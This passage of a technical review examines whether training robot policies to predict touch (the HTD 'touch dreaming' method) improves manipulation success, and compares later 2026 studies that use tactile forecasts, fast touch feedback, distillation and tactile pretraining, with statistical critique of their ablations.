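In the preprint's first version, from 14 April, Niu and colleagues reported that both kinds of touch prediction beat using touch only as an input, on both tasks and on average. In the 27 April revision, they reported that only latent prediction improved towel folding and the average success rate, so insertion is the only task where predicting raw readings may still have helped. The 30% figure did not change, so the correction concerns how the version that predicts raw touch compares with the one that predicts nothing.

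The first version supported the claim that learning to anticipate contact helps a policy whatever form the prediction takes, but the revised results support this only when the policy predicts a suitable target. ImplicitRDP's results with a robot arm also support the narrower claim, since predicting raw force helped that policy much less than predicting its virtual target.

Cloth may be a particularly bad case for raw readings. A towel pushes back less than a cup or a wooden block, so more of the sensor signal is noise. This is a guess, but trials with a stiff cloth and a soft one could test it.

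The revision also limits how much touch dreaming can have contributed in these two tasks. If predicting raw readings produced no more successes than predicting nothing, then the full policy's lead over the version that predicts nothing can't be larger than its 30% lead over the raw-touch version. Suppose that, out of 40 trials, the full policy completed 26 and the raw-touch version 20. The version that predicts nothing must then have completed 20 to 25, so touch dreaming added between one and six successes. Even with the most favourable pair of counts, 39 and 30, it added at most nine, or 22.5 percentage points.

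The 90.9% lead over ACT covers all five tasks, so the ablation's figures can't be subtracted from it. But if HTD's relative lead over ACT was the same on the insertion and the towel, touch dreaming could have multiplied the success rate by at most 1.3. The rest of the design would then have let HTD complete at least about 47% more trials than ACT without touch dreaming (1.909/1.3 ≈ 1.47).

### Why an added sense may not help

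The ablation's most surprising result is that giving HTD touch readings without having it predict them slightly lowered its average success rate, compared with the version that had no touch. The version with touch as an input did better at towel folding but no better at the insertion. If the improvement on the towel was in completed trials, this version must have lost more successes on the insertion than it gained on the towel. Yet touch should be most useful in the insertion, where the fingers hide the contact from the cameras.

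The samples are too small to show that touch readings do harm. With success rates near 50% and 40 trials per version, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions extends about 22 points either way, so touch as an input could have had a moderate benefit that these trials missed. Still, the disappointing result is harder to dismiss because ACT, a different network, showed a similar pattern over more tasks, doing better with touch on only some of the five.

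Niu and colleagues point out that tactile readings are sparse and noisy, which makes them hard to learn from. The way the robot learns suggests further reasons.

A policy trained by behavioral cloning can only copy what its demonstrations contain, and the operator apparently had to judge contact by eye. If a corner of the block caught the rim and the operator didn't notice, the recorded command continued unchanged even though the fingertip sensors registered the jam, so the policy learns to continue too. The touch readings are useful only where they supply information that the operator could see but the robot's cameras could not, or where they help the policy recognise which stage of the task it has reached.

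The readings can also mislead the policy. A hand registers firm pressure because the operator told it to close a moment earlier, and the operator then usually keeps it closed. A policy can therefore match the recordings well by learning to grip whenever the fingertips register pressure. When the robot acts on its own, a finger may brush the top of the block before the hand is around it, and the rule would then close the hand too early. Skilled operators seldom brush the block by accident, so the recordings contain few examples that would correct the mistake. Researchers call this problem causal confusion, because the policy treats a consequence of earlier actions as a reason for the next one.

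A third danger is that the network learns chance patterns. The two hands supply 2,124 pressure readings, but there are only 193 demonstrations of the insertion. If one sensor's resting value crept upward during an afternoon in which the block happened to start further and further to the left, a network could use that sensor as a clue to the block's position. It would predict the recorded actions slightly better but reach for the wrong place on another day. Images contain chance patterns too, but HTD's image encoders are pretrained, while its touch encoder has to learn everything from a few hours of recordings.

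Touch dreaming should help most with a policy that ignores touch, because a network needs the present touch readings to forecast future ones. It may do less to stop a policy from learning chance patterns in the readings, and predicting raw readings could even make that problem worse. If a sensor's resting value has drifted upward, it will still be too high half a second later, so a network can forecast raw readings more accurately by keeping track of the error. A latent can leave the error out, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will.

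Causal confusion could also persist. The current pressure on a fingertip is a good predictor of the pressure a moment later, so forecasting touch may strengthen the association between pressure and continued gripping. The remedy is probably different data, such as demonstrations in which the operator touches the block in the wrong place and then recovers.

### Predictions in two recorded runs

The team compared predicted and actual touch in one run of tea serving and one of towel folding. They plotted the forces for every finger, and the predictions followed the actual forces well. For the latents, they measured similarity over time by the straight-line distance between the predicted and actual lists of numbers, and they showed the lists themselves for one finger in each run. The latents matched well during steady contact and less well when contact changed suddenly, often just as force spiked.

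Niu and colleagues attribute the mismatches to sensor noise as well as to surprises partway through a chunk. They argue that the actual latents vary with the noise, while the predicted ones are steadier and follow the meaningful changes in contact more closely. That may be true, but it makes the comparison a weak test of whether the policy understands contact, because even a mismatch can count as evidence that the policy's prediction was better than the measurement.

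A steady forecast is also weak evidence of understanding. If a reading fluctuates at random between 90 and 110, the forecast with the smallest average error is close to 100 every time. A network can therefore produce a smooth forecast because it can't predict the fluctuations. To show that the predictions are closer than the sensor readings to the true contact, the team would need an independent measurement, such as a force sensor built into the cup.

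The force forecasts are the stronger part of this evidence because their targets are the hand's force readings, which training cannot change. The target latents, however, come from a copy of the policy's own touch encoder, so a close match may reflect how the encoder represents touch as well as how accurate the forecast is.

The cosine similarity between predicted and actual latents can be high even when the policy predicts the wrong kind of contact. Suppose the encoder gives every contact a latent whose first number is 10 and uses only the second number to distinguish a firm grip, (10, 1), from a slip, (10, −1). If the policy predicts a firm grip when the cup is slipping, the cosine similarity of the two latents is still 99/101, or about 0.98, and the distance between them is 2, about a fifth of their length.

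Firm contact gave HTD's latents distinct patterns, so a complete collapse is unlikely. But those patterns don't show how much of the similarity comes from a part that all the latents share.

A simple check would be to compare each prediction with the actual latent from a random other moment in the same run. If these pairs were almost as similar as the matched ones, the high similarity in the graphs would mean little. A more demanding check would be to freeze the touch encoder and train a small network to estimate a contact's position and strength from the latents alone. If the network were accurate on contacts it had not seen in training, the latents would contain that information.

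Neither of the displayed runs is an insertion, the task that depends most on reacting to a sudden contact.

### The missing experiments

The most useful missing experiment is to add touch dreaming to plain ACT. The change seems practical because the dream heads only need output tokens as input, and ACT's Transformer produces outputs too. If ACT with touch dreaming did nearly as well as HTD, the extra predictions would explain most of HTD's advantage over ACT. If it did about as well as ordinary ACT, the predictions would either matter little or depend on some other part of HTD, such as its separate tokens for each finger. Other groups ran similar comparisons with their own policies later in 2026.

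Testing a version that forecasts only the hand-joint forces would also show how much of the benefit comes from those forecasts, which need no target encoder and carry no risk of collapse. If they accounted for most of it, touch dreaming could work on hands that measure joint forces but have no pressure sensors in the skin. Such hands would be cheaper to build and have fewer parts to fail. The comparison between raw readings and latents doesn't show this, because the full policy always forecasts forces as well.

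The team could also withhold touch from the policy's inputs but still train it to predict touch, so it would have to anticipate contact from the images and the robot's joint positions. If this worked well enough, a laboratory could record demonstrations with one pair of touch-sensing hands and run the trained policy on robots without touch sensors. Those robots would probably still struggle with the T-shaped slot, where the cameras capture little of the contact.

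Testing the three reduced versions on the other three tasks, with 20 trials of each version per task, would take 180 more trials. These would show whether touch dreaming helps with books, litter and tea, and the tea-serving trials would also show how much HTD gains from its separate walking head. Small differences would still be hard to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% would require about 170 trials of each version, and the ablation had 40.

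## Later studies that predict touch only during training, June to November 2026

Niu and colleagues' ablation did not settle how much of HTD's success comes from predicting touch. Between June and November 2026, other groups published studies on this question, all with more trials per version than the ablation. Like HTD, two of the studies added touch prediction to a policy's training and dropped it when the robot acted. Another trained with touch and then removed the sensors altogether. Two more tested tactile pretraining, which HTD doesn't use.

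### A humanoid that feels with its back and arms

The test closest to HTD came in September. In *Uni-VLaT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) dressed a Unitree G1 humanoid in a torso garment and two sleeves of pressure-sensing fabric, with 624 sensors in total. The robot had no dexterous hands, so it swept, held and hugged things with its arms. The policy was adapted from Isaac-GR00T, Nvidia's VLA for humanoids, and trained on just over two hours of demonstrations covering five tasks.

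Uni-VLaT borrows HTD's loss for its touch training and also uses an EMA target encoder. Wang and colleagues give the settings missing from the HTD preprint: β is 1, the decay is 0.99, and the touch loss has a weight of 0.05. Their full policy also predicts latents of the robot's joint state and of its camera images, each with a loss weight of 0.005. The policy makes these predictions only during training, because the researchers remove the prediction heads and target encoders before the robot acts.

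They compared four versions, running each one 20 times on every task. In back-tap walking, the robot must walk while a person touches its back and stop when the touch ends. In the other tasks, it sweeps five objects across a table, holds a basket while someone loads it, hugs a person, or sweeps rubbish into a box and carries the box to a bin.

| Successes in 20 trials | No touch | Touch as input only | Touch predicted | Touch, joint state and images predicted |
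|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-tap walking | 0 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Table sweeping | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Basket loading | 6 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Hugging | 11 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cleanup | 6 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| All tasks (100 trials) | 32 | 68 | 69 | 75 |

Using touch as an input added 36 points, though back-tap walking inflates this gain because a robot without touch input can't detect the tap that signals it to walk. Predicting touch, the core of HTD's method, added one point. On the other four tasks, the versions with and without touch prediction each completed 51 of 80 trials. Predicting all three senses added 7 points over using touch only as an input, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 19, so even that gain could be due to chance.

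The short forecast may be part of the reason. Uni-VLaT predicts touch 20 to 80 milliseconds ahead, while its action chunks last 0.8 seconds. The pressure of a basket on a forearm barely changes in 80 milliseconds, so a network can forecast it well by repeating the current reading, and it learns little from doing so. The tasks also involve broad contact with the arms and back, which gives a longer and less localised signal than a fingertip catching the rim of a slot.

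Some ways of predicting may work worse than not predicting at all. Wang and colleagues tested three variants of their full policy on table sweeping, with ten trials each. One made its predictions from features of all the senses instead of from the touch tokens alone, and succeeded 4 times. Another used the touch tokens before they had mixed with the other senses, and succeeded 3 times. The last predicted how much each latent would change instead of its future value, and succeeded twice. The version that predicted nothing had succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. All three variants had lower success rates than that, though ten trials each is very few. The researchers suggest that the last variant did poorly because changes between latents are small and noise easily hides them.

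They also adapted a second VLA, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and its table-sweeping score rose from 30% to 60%. The 30% came from a policy without touch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting touch.

### Adding touch to a pretrained policy

In October, *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) forecast touch much further ahead. The real robot was a six-joint arm with a two-fingered gripper and a gel-based camera sensor on each finger. The team also started from π0.5 and added a "tactile expert", a Transformer with its own weights that processes touch alongside the part of the policy that generates actions. The policy learned each task from 50 demonstrations.

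During training, the tactile expert forecasts touch latents at ten moments, from 5 to 50 steps ahead. On the real arm, which takes 20 steps a second, the furthest forecast is 2.5 seconds ahead. The targets come from T3, an encoder that other researchers had pretrained on touch data. T3 stays frozen, so the targets can't collapse or drift.

SimpleTouch generates both actions and touch forecasts by flow matching, a method similar to diffusion. Training mixes a recorded value *x* with random noise ε to give τε + (1 − τ)*x*, where τ lies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference ε − *x*. To generate an action, the network starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of its predicted difference in each of ten steps. For example, if *x* is 3 and ε is 1, the difference is −2, and with perfect predictions the network ends at 1 − 10 × 0.1 × (−2) = 3.

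The touch forecasts will be absent when the policy acts, so it must not depend on them. Yang and colleagues prevent this dependence by restricting which tokens can use information from which others.

| Tokens | What they can read besides one another |
|---|---|
| Images, instruction and joint state | nothing |
| Current touch | nothing |
| Future touch (training only) | images, instruction, joint state and current touch |
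| Actions | images, instruction, joint state and current touch |

The action tokens never attend to the future-touch tokens, so removing the future-touch tokens after training doesn't change the actions. Learning to forecast touch still shapes the policy, because the same tactile expert processes current and future touch. For example, to forecast how a bottle will press on the fingers as it reaches a shelf, the expert may have to represent the bottle's current tilt, which the action tokens can then use. HTD makes its forecasts from the tokens that produce the actions, while in SimpleTouch the future-touch tokens can't attend to the action tokens.

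The ablation was only in simulation, on four tasks with 100 trials each. The average success rate was 39.0% without touch and 68.8% with touch as an input but no prediction. With prediction added, it was 74.3%, or 297 successes in 400 trials instead of 275. The 95% interval for the gain from prediction runs from about −1 to 12 points. More than half of the extra successes came from putting a bottle on a shelf, where the success rate rose from 37% to 50%. Pulling out a key and inserting a tube into an angled hole each gained 2 points.

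Predicting only the last of the ten moments gave 68.5%, no better than predicting nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy learns from how contact develops leading up to that moment. If so, a long forecast that skips the middle of a movement may teach the policy as little as one that ends after 80 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues also compared discarding the touch forecasts with using them to act, which HTD's trials did not do. They trained two other versions with the same touch targets. One generated future touch and actions together and succeeded in 70.3% of trials. The other generated future touch first, based its actions on it, and succeeded in 67.3%. The training-only version succeeded in 74.3%. It also produced an action chunk faster, in 0.62 seconds, against 1.02 and 1.46 for the other two. The researchers suggest that when a policy acts on its forecasts, errors in the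 forecasts carry over into its actions. The 4-point lead over the first alternative could be chance, and these are simulated tasks with a gripper, but the results give no sign that HTD loses much by discarding its forecasts.

On the real arm, SimpleTouch completed 57 of 80 trials, compared with 30 for π0.5 without touch. The tasks included sorting mahjong tiles by feel and wiping a board. The team did not test a version without prediction on the real arm, so most of that gain may come from having touch.

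### Removing the touch sensors

If touch is useful mainly during training, a robot might not need touch sensors afterwards. Nazari and colleagues describe earlier methods of this kind, such as VITaL, which trains a camera encoder to match touch readings from the same moment. The encoder still benefits from this training when the robot later acts without touch.

In November, several of the SimpleTouch researchers tried a more direct approach in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used a trained SimpleTouch policy as a teacher. The student was π0.5, which received camera images and joint positions but no touch data. HTD's balance controller was trained in a similar way, with a teacher that received data on when each foot was on the ground.

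The training uses recorded demonstrations, and the robot doesn't have to practise. For each recorded moment, the student starts from noise and takes some of its ten steps towards an action. Both networks then receive this half-finished action and the same images, and the teacher also receives the recorded touch. The loss is

*L* = *D* + 0.01*H* + *G*

where *D* is the squared difference between the two networks' next predictions, *H* is the squared difference between their internal signals, averaged over 18 layers, and *G* is the student's ordinary error on the demonstrated action. The student never predicts touch. It learns to act as the teacher does after feeling the contact, and to represent the situation in a similar way. The internal signals matter a great deal: without *H*, the student's success rate in simulation fell from 77.5% to 65.0%.

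On four simulated tasks with 100 trials each, π0.5 trained without a teacher succeeded in 61.5% of trials, the student in 77.5% and the teacher in 79.5%. On a real Franka arm, with 20 trials of each of four tasks, the rates were 50%, 72.5% and 76.25%. The student therefore gained most of the benefit of touch without touch sensors.

Part of the gain comes from having a teacher at all. When Yang and colleagues left *G* out of the loss, the student reached 66.0% with a teacher that lacked touch and 74.5% with one that had it. The difference of 8.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 15, is the best estimate of what touch contributed. The student improved at lifting a can and inserting a tube, and its results on the other two tasks didn't change.

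On other simulated tasks, the student lost nearly all of the teacher's gains. The teacher inserted a test tube into an angled hole in 85% of trials, but the student managed only 25%, the same as a policy trained without touch. The hole can have either of two angles, and the policy has to find out which by touching it. If the camera image looks the same in both cases, a student without touch can only guess. In a task that involves classifying a grasped object, the teacher succeeded in 99% of trials and the student in 51%. Yang and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the student lacked information or its training failed, but missing information would explain these results well.

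The student also depends heavily on its cameras. When the researchers randomly rotated the cameras, the teacher still inserted the tube in 99% of trials, but the student's success rate fell from 92% to 58%, again matching the rate of the policy trained without touch.

These results suggest that the humanoid should keep its touch sensors for the T-shaped block, where the fingers hide the slot. A student without them might do better on the book, whose position the cameras can see. Nobody has tested either case, and the distillation trials used grippers, which block the view less than a five-fingered hand does.

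### What pretraining on touch adds

HTD learns its touch encoder from a few hours of demonstrations. In June, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FTP-1*, instead pretrained an entire policy on about 3,000 hours of recordings of people and robots using 21 kinds of touch sensor, more than 600 times as much data as HTD had. FTP-1 sorts touch readings by the part of the hand they come from, so that sensors of different designs can share one tactile Transformer. It doesn't predict touch, but its developers call touch prediction a promising next step.

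The developers sent FTP-1 to other institutions, which trained it further on their own robots and tasks. On three tasks that used two kinds of sensor absent from its pretraining, it completed 28 of 60 trials. The same network without the tactile pretraining completed 9, no more than π0.5 did without touch. One of the new sensors measured pressure across a grid, which makes it more similar to HTD's sensors than a gel camera is. With that sensor, FTP-1 wiped a board successfully in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 6 without the pretraining.

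Some of this benefit could come from pretraining on more movements rather than from touch. To check, Yuan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on the same robot recordings without the touch data. It then reached 57.0% on six simulated tasks, compared with 66.7% for FTP-1, so pretraining with touch seems to help beyond the effect of the extra movements.

SimpleTouch averaged 77.5% on the same six simulated tasks, 10.8 points more than FTP-1, after only 50 demonstrations of each task. But 6.5 points of that lead came from checking its sensors more often in the two insertion tasks, where it carried out only the first half of each action chunk before taking new camera and touch readings. When it carried out whole chunks in every task, it averaged 71.0%. SimpleTouch also benefited from pretraining of its own, since T3 had learned from more than three million touch samples. Its results are evidence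 against the need to pretrain a whole policy with touch, but they don't justify HTD's choice to pretrain nothing on touch.

In November, Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment that tested touch encoders like T3 directly, in *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They ran 5,136 trials on a real arm with a gel sensor on each of its two fingers. Every policy used the same diffusion method and learned each task from 32 demonstrations. The researchers trained each policy from several random starting points, which shows how much the results vary between training runs.

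They first compared seven pretrained touch encoders with ResNet, the ordinary image network that HTD uses for its cameras. Robots averaged a 54.2% success rate over four tasks when ResNet processed the touch images. The pretrained encoders ranged from 47.9% to 67.4%, and three of the seven did worse than ResNet. One of the three was T3, at 48.6%, even though it worked well for SimpleTouch.

Murooka and colleagues then tested three ways of training the best encoder, a version of Meta's Sparsh, with 720 trials of each. Starting from random weights gave 38.8%, keeping the pretrained weights frozen gave 65.3%, and training them further gave 81.7%. SimpleTouch did slightly better with a frozen encoder, 74.3% against 70.5%, so the best method may depend on the encoder and the policy that uses it.

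The low result from random weights may not apply to HTD, which also trains its touch encoder from random weights. Sparsh is a large Transformer that is hard to train on 32 demonstrations, while HTD's encoder consists of small convolutional networks and had 72 to 193 demonstrations per task. Sparsh also reads gel images, so it can't directly replace an encoder for 1,062 pressure readings. FTP-1 accepts such readings, and fine-tuning it on the humanoid's demonstrations would be a fairer test of what HTD loses by starting from random weights.

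Murooka and colleagues also tested touch prediction. Before training the policy, they trained the Sparsh encoder on demonstrations of the same task to predict the touch latent one step (0.1 seconds) ahead from the two latest touch images and the robot's action. The average success rate rose from 51.2% to 54.8%, with 480 trials of each version. The rate rose on three tasks and fell on the fourth, inserting a pen refill into its barrel. Here too, the robot doesn't predict touch when it acts, but the encoder learns to predict touch before the policy is trained rather than during that training.

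### How consistent is the benefit?

In *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a review released in October 2026, Xiang, Wang and Yuan (2027) cite six studies that use touch prediction as an extra training task, covering imitation learning, reinforcement learning and VLAs. They write that these studies consistently report better performance than the same kind of policy without prediction, with no extra computation when the robot acts. They also note that adding touch to a policy as a plain input often brings no improvement.

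The table compares the verdict with the ablations for which success rates are available. It includes ImplicitRDP, the December 2025 method that predicts a "virtual target" derived from force. The intervals treat every trial as independent and ignore differences between training runs.

| What the policy predicts in training | Trials per version | Without prediction | With prediction | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
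|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual target (ImplicitRDP) | 40 | 30% | 90% | 43 to 77 |
| Touch (Uni-VLaT) | 100 | 68% | 69% | −12 to 14 |
| Touch, joint state and images (Uni-VLaT) | 100 | 68% | 75% | −5 to 19 |
| Touch at ten future moments (SimpleTouch, simulated) | 400 | 68.8% | 74.3% | −1 to 12 |
| Touch at the last moment only (SimpleTouch, simulated) | 400 | 68.8% | 68.5% | −7 to 6 |
| Touch one step ahead, before policy training (Murooka and colleagues) | 480 | 51.2% | 54.8% | −3 to 10 |

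The claim about added computation holds for every method here, because each one discards its predictions before the robot acts. The claim about performance is roughly right for averages, but only ImplicitRDP's gain is clearly larger than chance. The average gain across the three later studies is about 4 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 8, when each study is weighted by its precision and represented by its main version that predicts only touch. This small benefit varies by task, and hugging and pen insertion got worse. It also depends on what the model predicts. HTD gained nothing on average from predicting raw pressure readings, and SimpleTouch gained nothing from predicting a single distant moment.

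Reviews of published work also tend to make such methods look more reliable than they are. A group that finds its extra prediction task useless will usually drop it before publishing, and Xiang and colleagues could count only published studies. Murooka and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem, because they set out to compare training methods rather than promote one, and their gain is among the smaller ones.

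How much prediction helps may depend on how well a policy uses touch without it. The policies of ImplicitRDP and VTAM made little use of their force or touch readings until they were trained to predict something about force. In Uni-VLaT and SimpleTouch, adding touch as an input had already raised the success rate by 30 points or more, which left less room for prediction to improve it. HTD resembles ImplicitRDP and VTAM, since on average it did no better with touch as an input than without touch. If so, touch dreaming could have helped HTD by more than the 4-point average suggests, but by at most 22.5 points, the upper limit from HTD's own ablation.

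## Later studies that use touch forecasts or fast touch feedback while the robot acts

A robot trained with touch dreaming does not forecast touch while it works. Six studies from 2026 used robots that either keep forecasting touch as they act or react to touch faster than a policy that commits to action chunks can.

Both approaches tackle the problem that a robot partway through an action chunk doesn't respond to new touch readings. Suppose a cup starts to slip while friction still carries 90% of its weight. It slides about 5 mm in the first tenth of a second and 12 cm in half a second. A robot that responds after a tenth of a second can still tighten its grip, but if it waits half a second, it has probably dropped the cup.

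Shorter chunks help, but a large model may need most of one chunk's duration to compute the next. Forecasting touch once per chunk doesn't solve the problem either. If the forecast was for a firm grip and the cup slips, the remaining actions still depend on that grip.

### Generating touch and actions together

*Dream-Tac*, from June, builds on a pretrained video model to predict future touch and camera images and generate actions. All three outputs start as random noise, and a Transformer removes the noise from them together, step by step. The partly denoised actions can therefore draw on the partly denoised touch forecast, which SimpleTouch is designed to prevent.

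Touch provides little information during most of a task, so Dream-Tac gives it more weight when it changes. The model measures how much the images from the two fingertip sensors have changed since the previous frame and converts this into a number *g* between 0.15 and 1. It then adds 2*g* to the attention scores from other tokens to each touch token. Because attention weights are proportional to exp(score), this multiplies a touch token's weight relative to other tokens by about 1.35 when touch is steady and by up to 7.4 when it changes sharply.

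On a Franka arm with a gripper, Dream-Tac succeeded in 83.3% of trials across six tasks, with 20 trials per task. The best of four other policies, a video-based model without touch called Cosmos Policy, reached 51.7%. The tasks included peeling a cucumber and inserting a USB plug, though Dream-Tac inserted the plug in only 35% of trials. In another task, the robot had to identify a mahjong tile by feel with its cameras blocked. Dream-Tac succeeded every time and Cosmos Policy in 35% of trials, so this task accounts for about a third of the overall gap between them.

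Without touch, Dream-Tac's own network also succeeded in 51.7% of trials. Adding touch raised this to 74.2%, and giving more weight to touch signals that were changing raised it to 83.3%. Every version that sensed touch also forecast it, so these results don't separate the benefit of forecasting touch from the benefit of sensing it.

The forecasts are slow to compute. One chunk of 20 actions took 1.11 seconds at first, and the researchers cut this to 0.62 seconds by reusing results between similar denoising steps. A chunk lasts 0.67 seconds at the rate used to record the demonstrations, so even the faster version takes nearly that long to compute the next one.

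### Adding a fast touch layer

*T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from June, doesn't forecast touch and focuses on reacting quickly. The team was from UC Berkeley, Nvidia and other institutions, and its first author is not the Niu who led the touch-dreaming work. Like SimpleTouch, T-Rex generates actions by flow matching. It takes ten steps to turn noise into a finished chunk of actions. A slow "action expert", which uses the camera images and the instruction, takes the first six. The chunk is then 60% action and 40% noise, so the general movement is set but the details can still change.

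A "tactile expert" runs the last four steps using the current touch readings. After every four actions, it returns to the same half-finished chunk and recomputes the details with new readings. Each 16-action chunk therefore gets four touch updates, while the slow visual part runs only once.

The team tested T-Rex on a fixed-base robot with two five-fingered hands. The 12 tasks included opening a lock, moving an egg and screwing in a light bulb. The robot attempted each task 16 times, with partial credit on tasks that had several stages. T-Rex averaged 65%, compared with 35% for the best baseline, EgoScale, a policy that doesn't use touch and was pretrained on video of people at work.

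On six of the tasks, T-Rex averaged 65%. Its average fell to 42% without touch, and to 60% with touch but without the updates inside each chunk. The five-point drop could easily be chance, with 96 trials of each version, although the full version did better on all six tasks. Before learning each task, T-Rex had trained on 22,889 hours of human video and 100 hours of robot recordings with touch. Without any of this earlier training, it averaged 18%.

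*TouchWorld* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, July 2026) combines forecasts with fast reactions. A planner splits an instruction into subtasks. For each one, a world model generates a short clip of what the cameras should record and the hands should feel as the subtask is completed. A policy then uses this clip as a goal to produce a chunk of 32 actions.

The fast layer adjusts those actions using recent touch and joint readings. If the policy proposes an action *â*, the robot carries out *â* + *d*, where *d* is a learned correction. In training, the target for *d* is the operator's action minus *â*. The robot computes new corrections every four actions. The world model is slow, but it runs only when the subtask or the state of the task changes.

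Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The six tasks included inserting a power plug, wiping a pot and pulling out a tissue. The researchers ran each task 100 times without interference and 100 times with a person moving the target or disturbing the grasp.

| Average success rate | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| TouchWorld | 65.0% | 53.7% |
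| FTP-1 | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 | 40.7% | 27.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 39.3% | 26.0% |

TouchWorld led FTP-1, the strongest baseline, by 15.7 points without interference and 18.5 points with it, so most of its advantage was present even when nobody disturbed the task. Both leads are far larger than chance would produce, but the 2.8-point increase could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 11.

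Removing touch hurt performance more than removing any other part of the system that the researchers tested. Removing the fast layer hurt especially in the trials with interference, as expected if its corrections help the robot recover.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the world model's forecasts with a simple rule that repeats the present touch, a check missing from the touch-dreaming work. They measured the overlap between the predicted and actual contact areas, dividing the area common to both by the area covered by either. The world model scored 52.7%, compared with 31.8% for the simple rule and 39.2% for looking up a similar case in the training data. The forecasts therefore contain information about future contact, though they are far from exact.

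### Revising the forecast within a chunk

TouchWorld keeps the same touch goal until the task moves on. *ReTouch*, from August, revises its forecast within each chunk of 16 actions. A slow network processes the images and the instruction, and a faster one forecasts touch latents and uses them to produce the actions. After 4, 8 and 12 actions, the faster network takes new touch readings, revises the forecast and recomputes the remaining actions.

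Like touch dreaming, ReTouch learns to forecast latents that another network computes from recorded future touch. In ReTouch, that network is a second action network rather than a copy of the touch encoder. It learns to produce the operator's actions from the future touch, so its latents should give more weight to the parts of touch that matter for choosing an action.

A full pass through ReTouch takes 52 milliseconds to compute and each revision takes about 20, which gives the 36 updates a second reported in the paper. The rate on the robot must be lower, because the hand carries out four actions between updates and holds still during each revision. At 30 actions a second, for example, the hand would get six or seven updates a second.

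The researchers tested ReTouch on an arm with a five-fingered hand, running 20 trials of each of seven tasks. Their reported success rates include credit for partial progress on six of the tasks. ReTouch averaged 83.6%, and the best baseline, Tactile-VLA, averaged 65.2%. Comparisons with versions of ReTouch that had parts removed help separate the effects of forecasting from those of fast feedback.

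| Touch forecast | Actions updated within the chunk | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Revised at each update | yes | 83.6% |
| Revised at each update | yes, but about one action late | 75.8% |
| Made once per chunk | yes | 68.4% |
| None | yes | 67.6% |
| Made once per chunk | no | 60.0% |

When the robot updated its actions within the chunk, adding a fixed forecast gained only 0.8 points. Revising the forecast added another 15.2 points, more than chance variation between trials would usually produce. With a fixed forecast, updating the actions added 8.4 points, which could be due to chance.

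An offline test casts some doubt on the size of the 15-point gain. The researchers ran one trained network on recorded demonstrations, with and without revising its forecast. During contact, revising the forecast reduced the error in the predicted actions by only 2%. For the robot trials, they trained the two versions separately, so part of the gain may come from differences between training runs. But small errors can compound on a real robot, which a test on recordings can't show.

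Performance was 7.8 points lower with late updates, and both versions in this comparison used the same trained network. The gap could still be due to chance. If it is real, delaying the corrections by even one action makes them noticeably less useful.

### Steering a finished policy by touch

In the systems above, the policy learns to use touch during training. *TouchGuide* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adds touch to a trained, camera-only policy without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues presented the method in July at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Sydney.

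They train a separate network to score how well a proposed action chunk fits the current images and touch. The network encodes the observation and the action as latents, and the score is their cosine similarity. Training raises the score for an observation and an action from the same moment of a demonstration and lowers it for pairs from different moments. When the policy generates a chunk from noise, the last few steps also shift the chunk in the direction that raises the score fastest. For instance, if a key sits crookedly in the gripper but the policy plans a straight insertion from the camera images, these shifts can adjust the plan to fit the key's angle.

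TouchGuide raised π0.5's average score from 35.9% to 58.0% over five tasks, with 20 trials each. The tasks included lacing a shoe, handing a potato chip from one arm to the other and opening a lock. Two of the five tasks allowed partial credit. Feeding touch directly into π0.5 lowered its average score to 30.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried steering π0.5 with forecasts of the touch and images that would follow an action. This averaged 36.2%, almost the same as π0.5 alone. They argue that in fine work, a tiny error in the action can change everything that follows, which makes forecasts unreliable and present contact a better guide. The result is evidence against one way of using forecasts, but the team adapted that method from earlier work and may not have achieved the best results it can give.

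TouchGuide needs a new scoring network for each task. It also steers the policy only while the policy generates a chunk of actions, so it doesn't help with a slip that happens while the robot carries out that chunk.

### A humanoid that carries with its arms and chest

*WT-UMI* (Jang, Gu and colleagues, Georgia Tech, June 2026) uses touch sensing for whole-body carrying. The researchers put pressure sensors on the palms, forearms and chest of a Unitree G1 humanoid and trained policies that use no cameras. They explicitly contrast their approach with touch dreaming, which doesn't use its forecasts to control force.

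WT-UMI's policy predicts where the palms should be over the next 0.4 seconds and how hard they should press. A controller compares the predicted force with the measured one 200 times a second and moves each palm in or out by

*K* × (predicted force − measured force)

If *K* is 1 mm per newton and the palm presses with 3 newtons instead of the intended 5, the controller moves the palm 2 mm further in. It also tilts the palm to bring the contact back towards its centre.

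In two other tasks, the robot helped a person carry a beam or a small table. The pattern of pressure on its body showed whether the person was pushing or pulling, and the policy turned this into walking commands. The robot took about 0.7 seconds to start moving. Jang and colleagues describe successful runs but give no success rates for these tasks.

The experiments measured success on three tasks in which the robot turns a yoga ball, a pillow or a bucket in its arms, with 25 trials per task for each setting. Across four policies, the force controller reduced the contact's drift from the centre of the palm by about 17%. The average success rate rose only from 75% to 77%.

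### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Dream-Tac scored 83.3%, ReTouch 83.6% and TouchWorld 65.0%, but they used different robots, tasks and scoring rules. Policies that appear in several of the studies show how much these differences affect the scores.

| Average score in tests of | π0.5 without touch | Reactive Diffusion Policy | Tactile-VLA | ViTacFormer | The study's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
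| Dream-Tac | 45.0% | – | – | – | 83.3% |
| TouchWorld | 40.7% | – | – | – | 65.0% |
| ReTouch | 51.5% | 31.6% | 65.2% | 33.1% | 83.6% |
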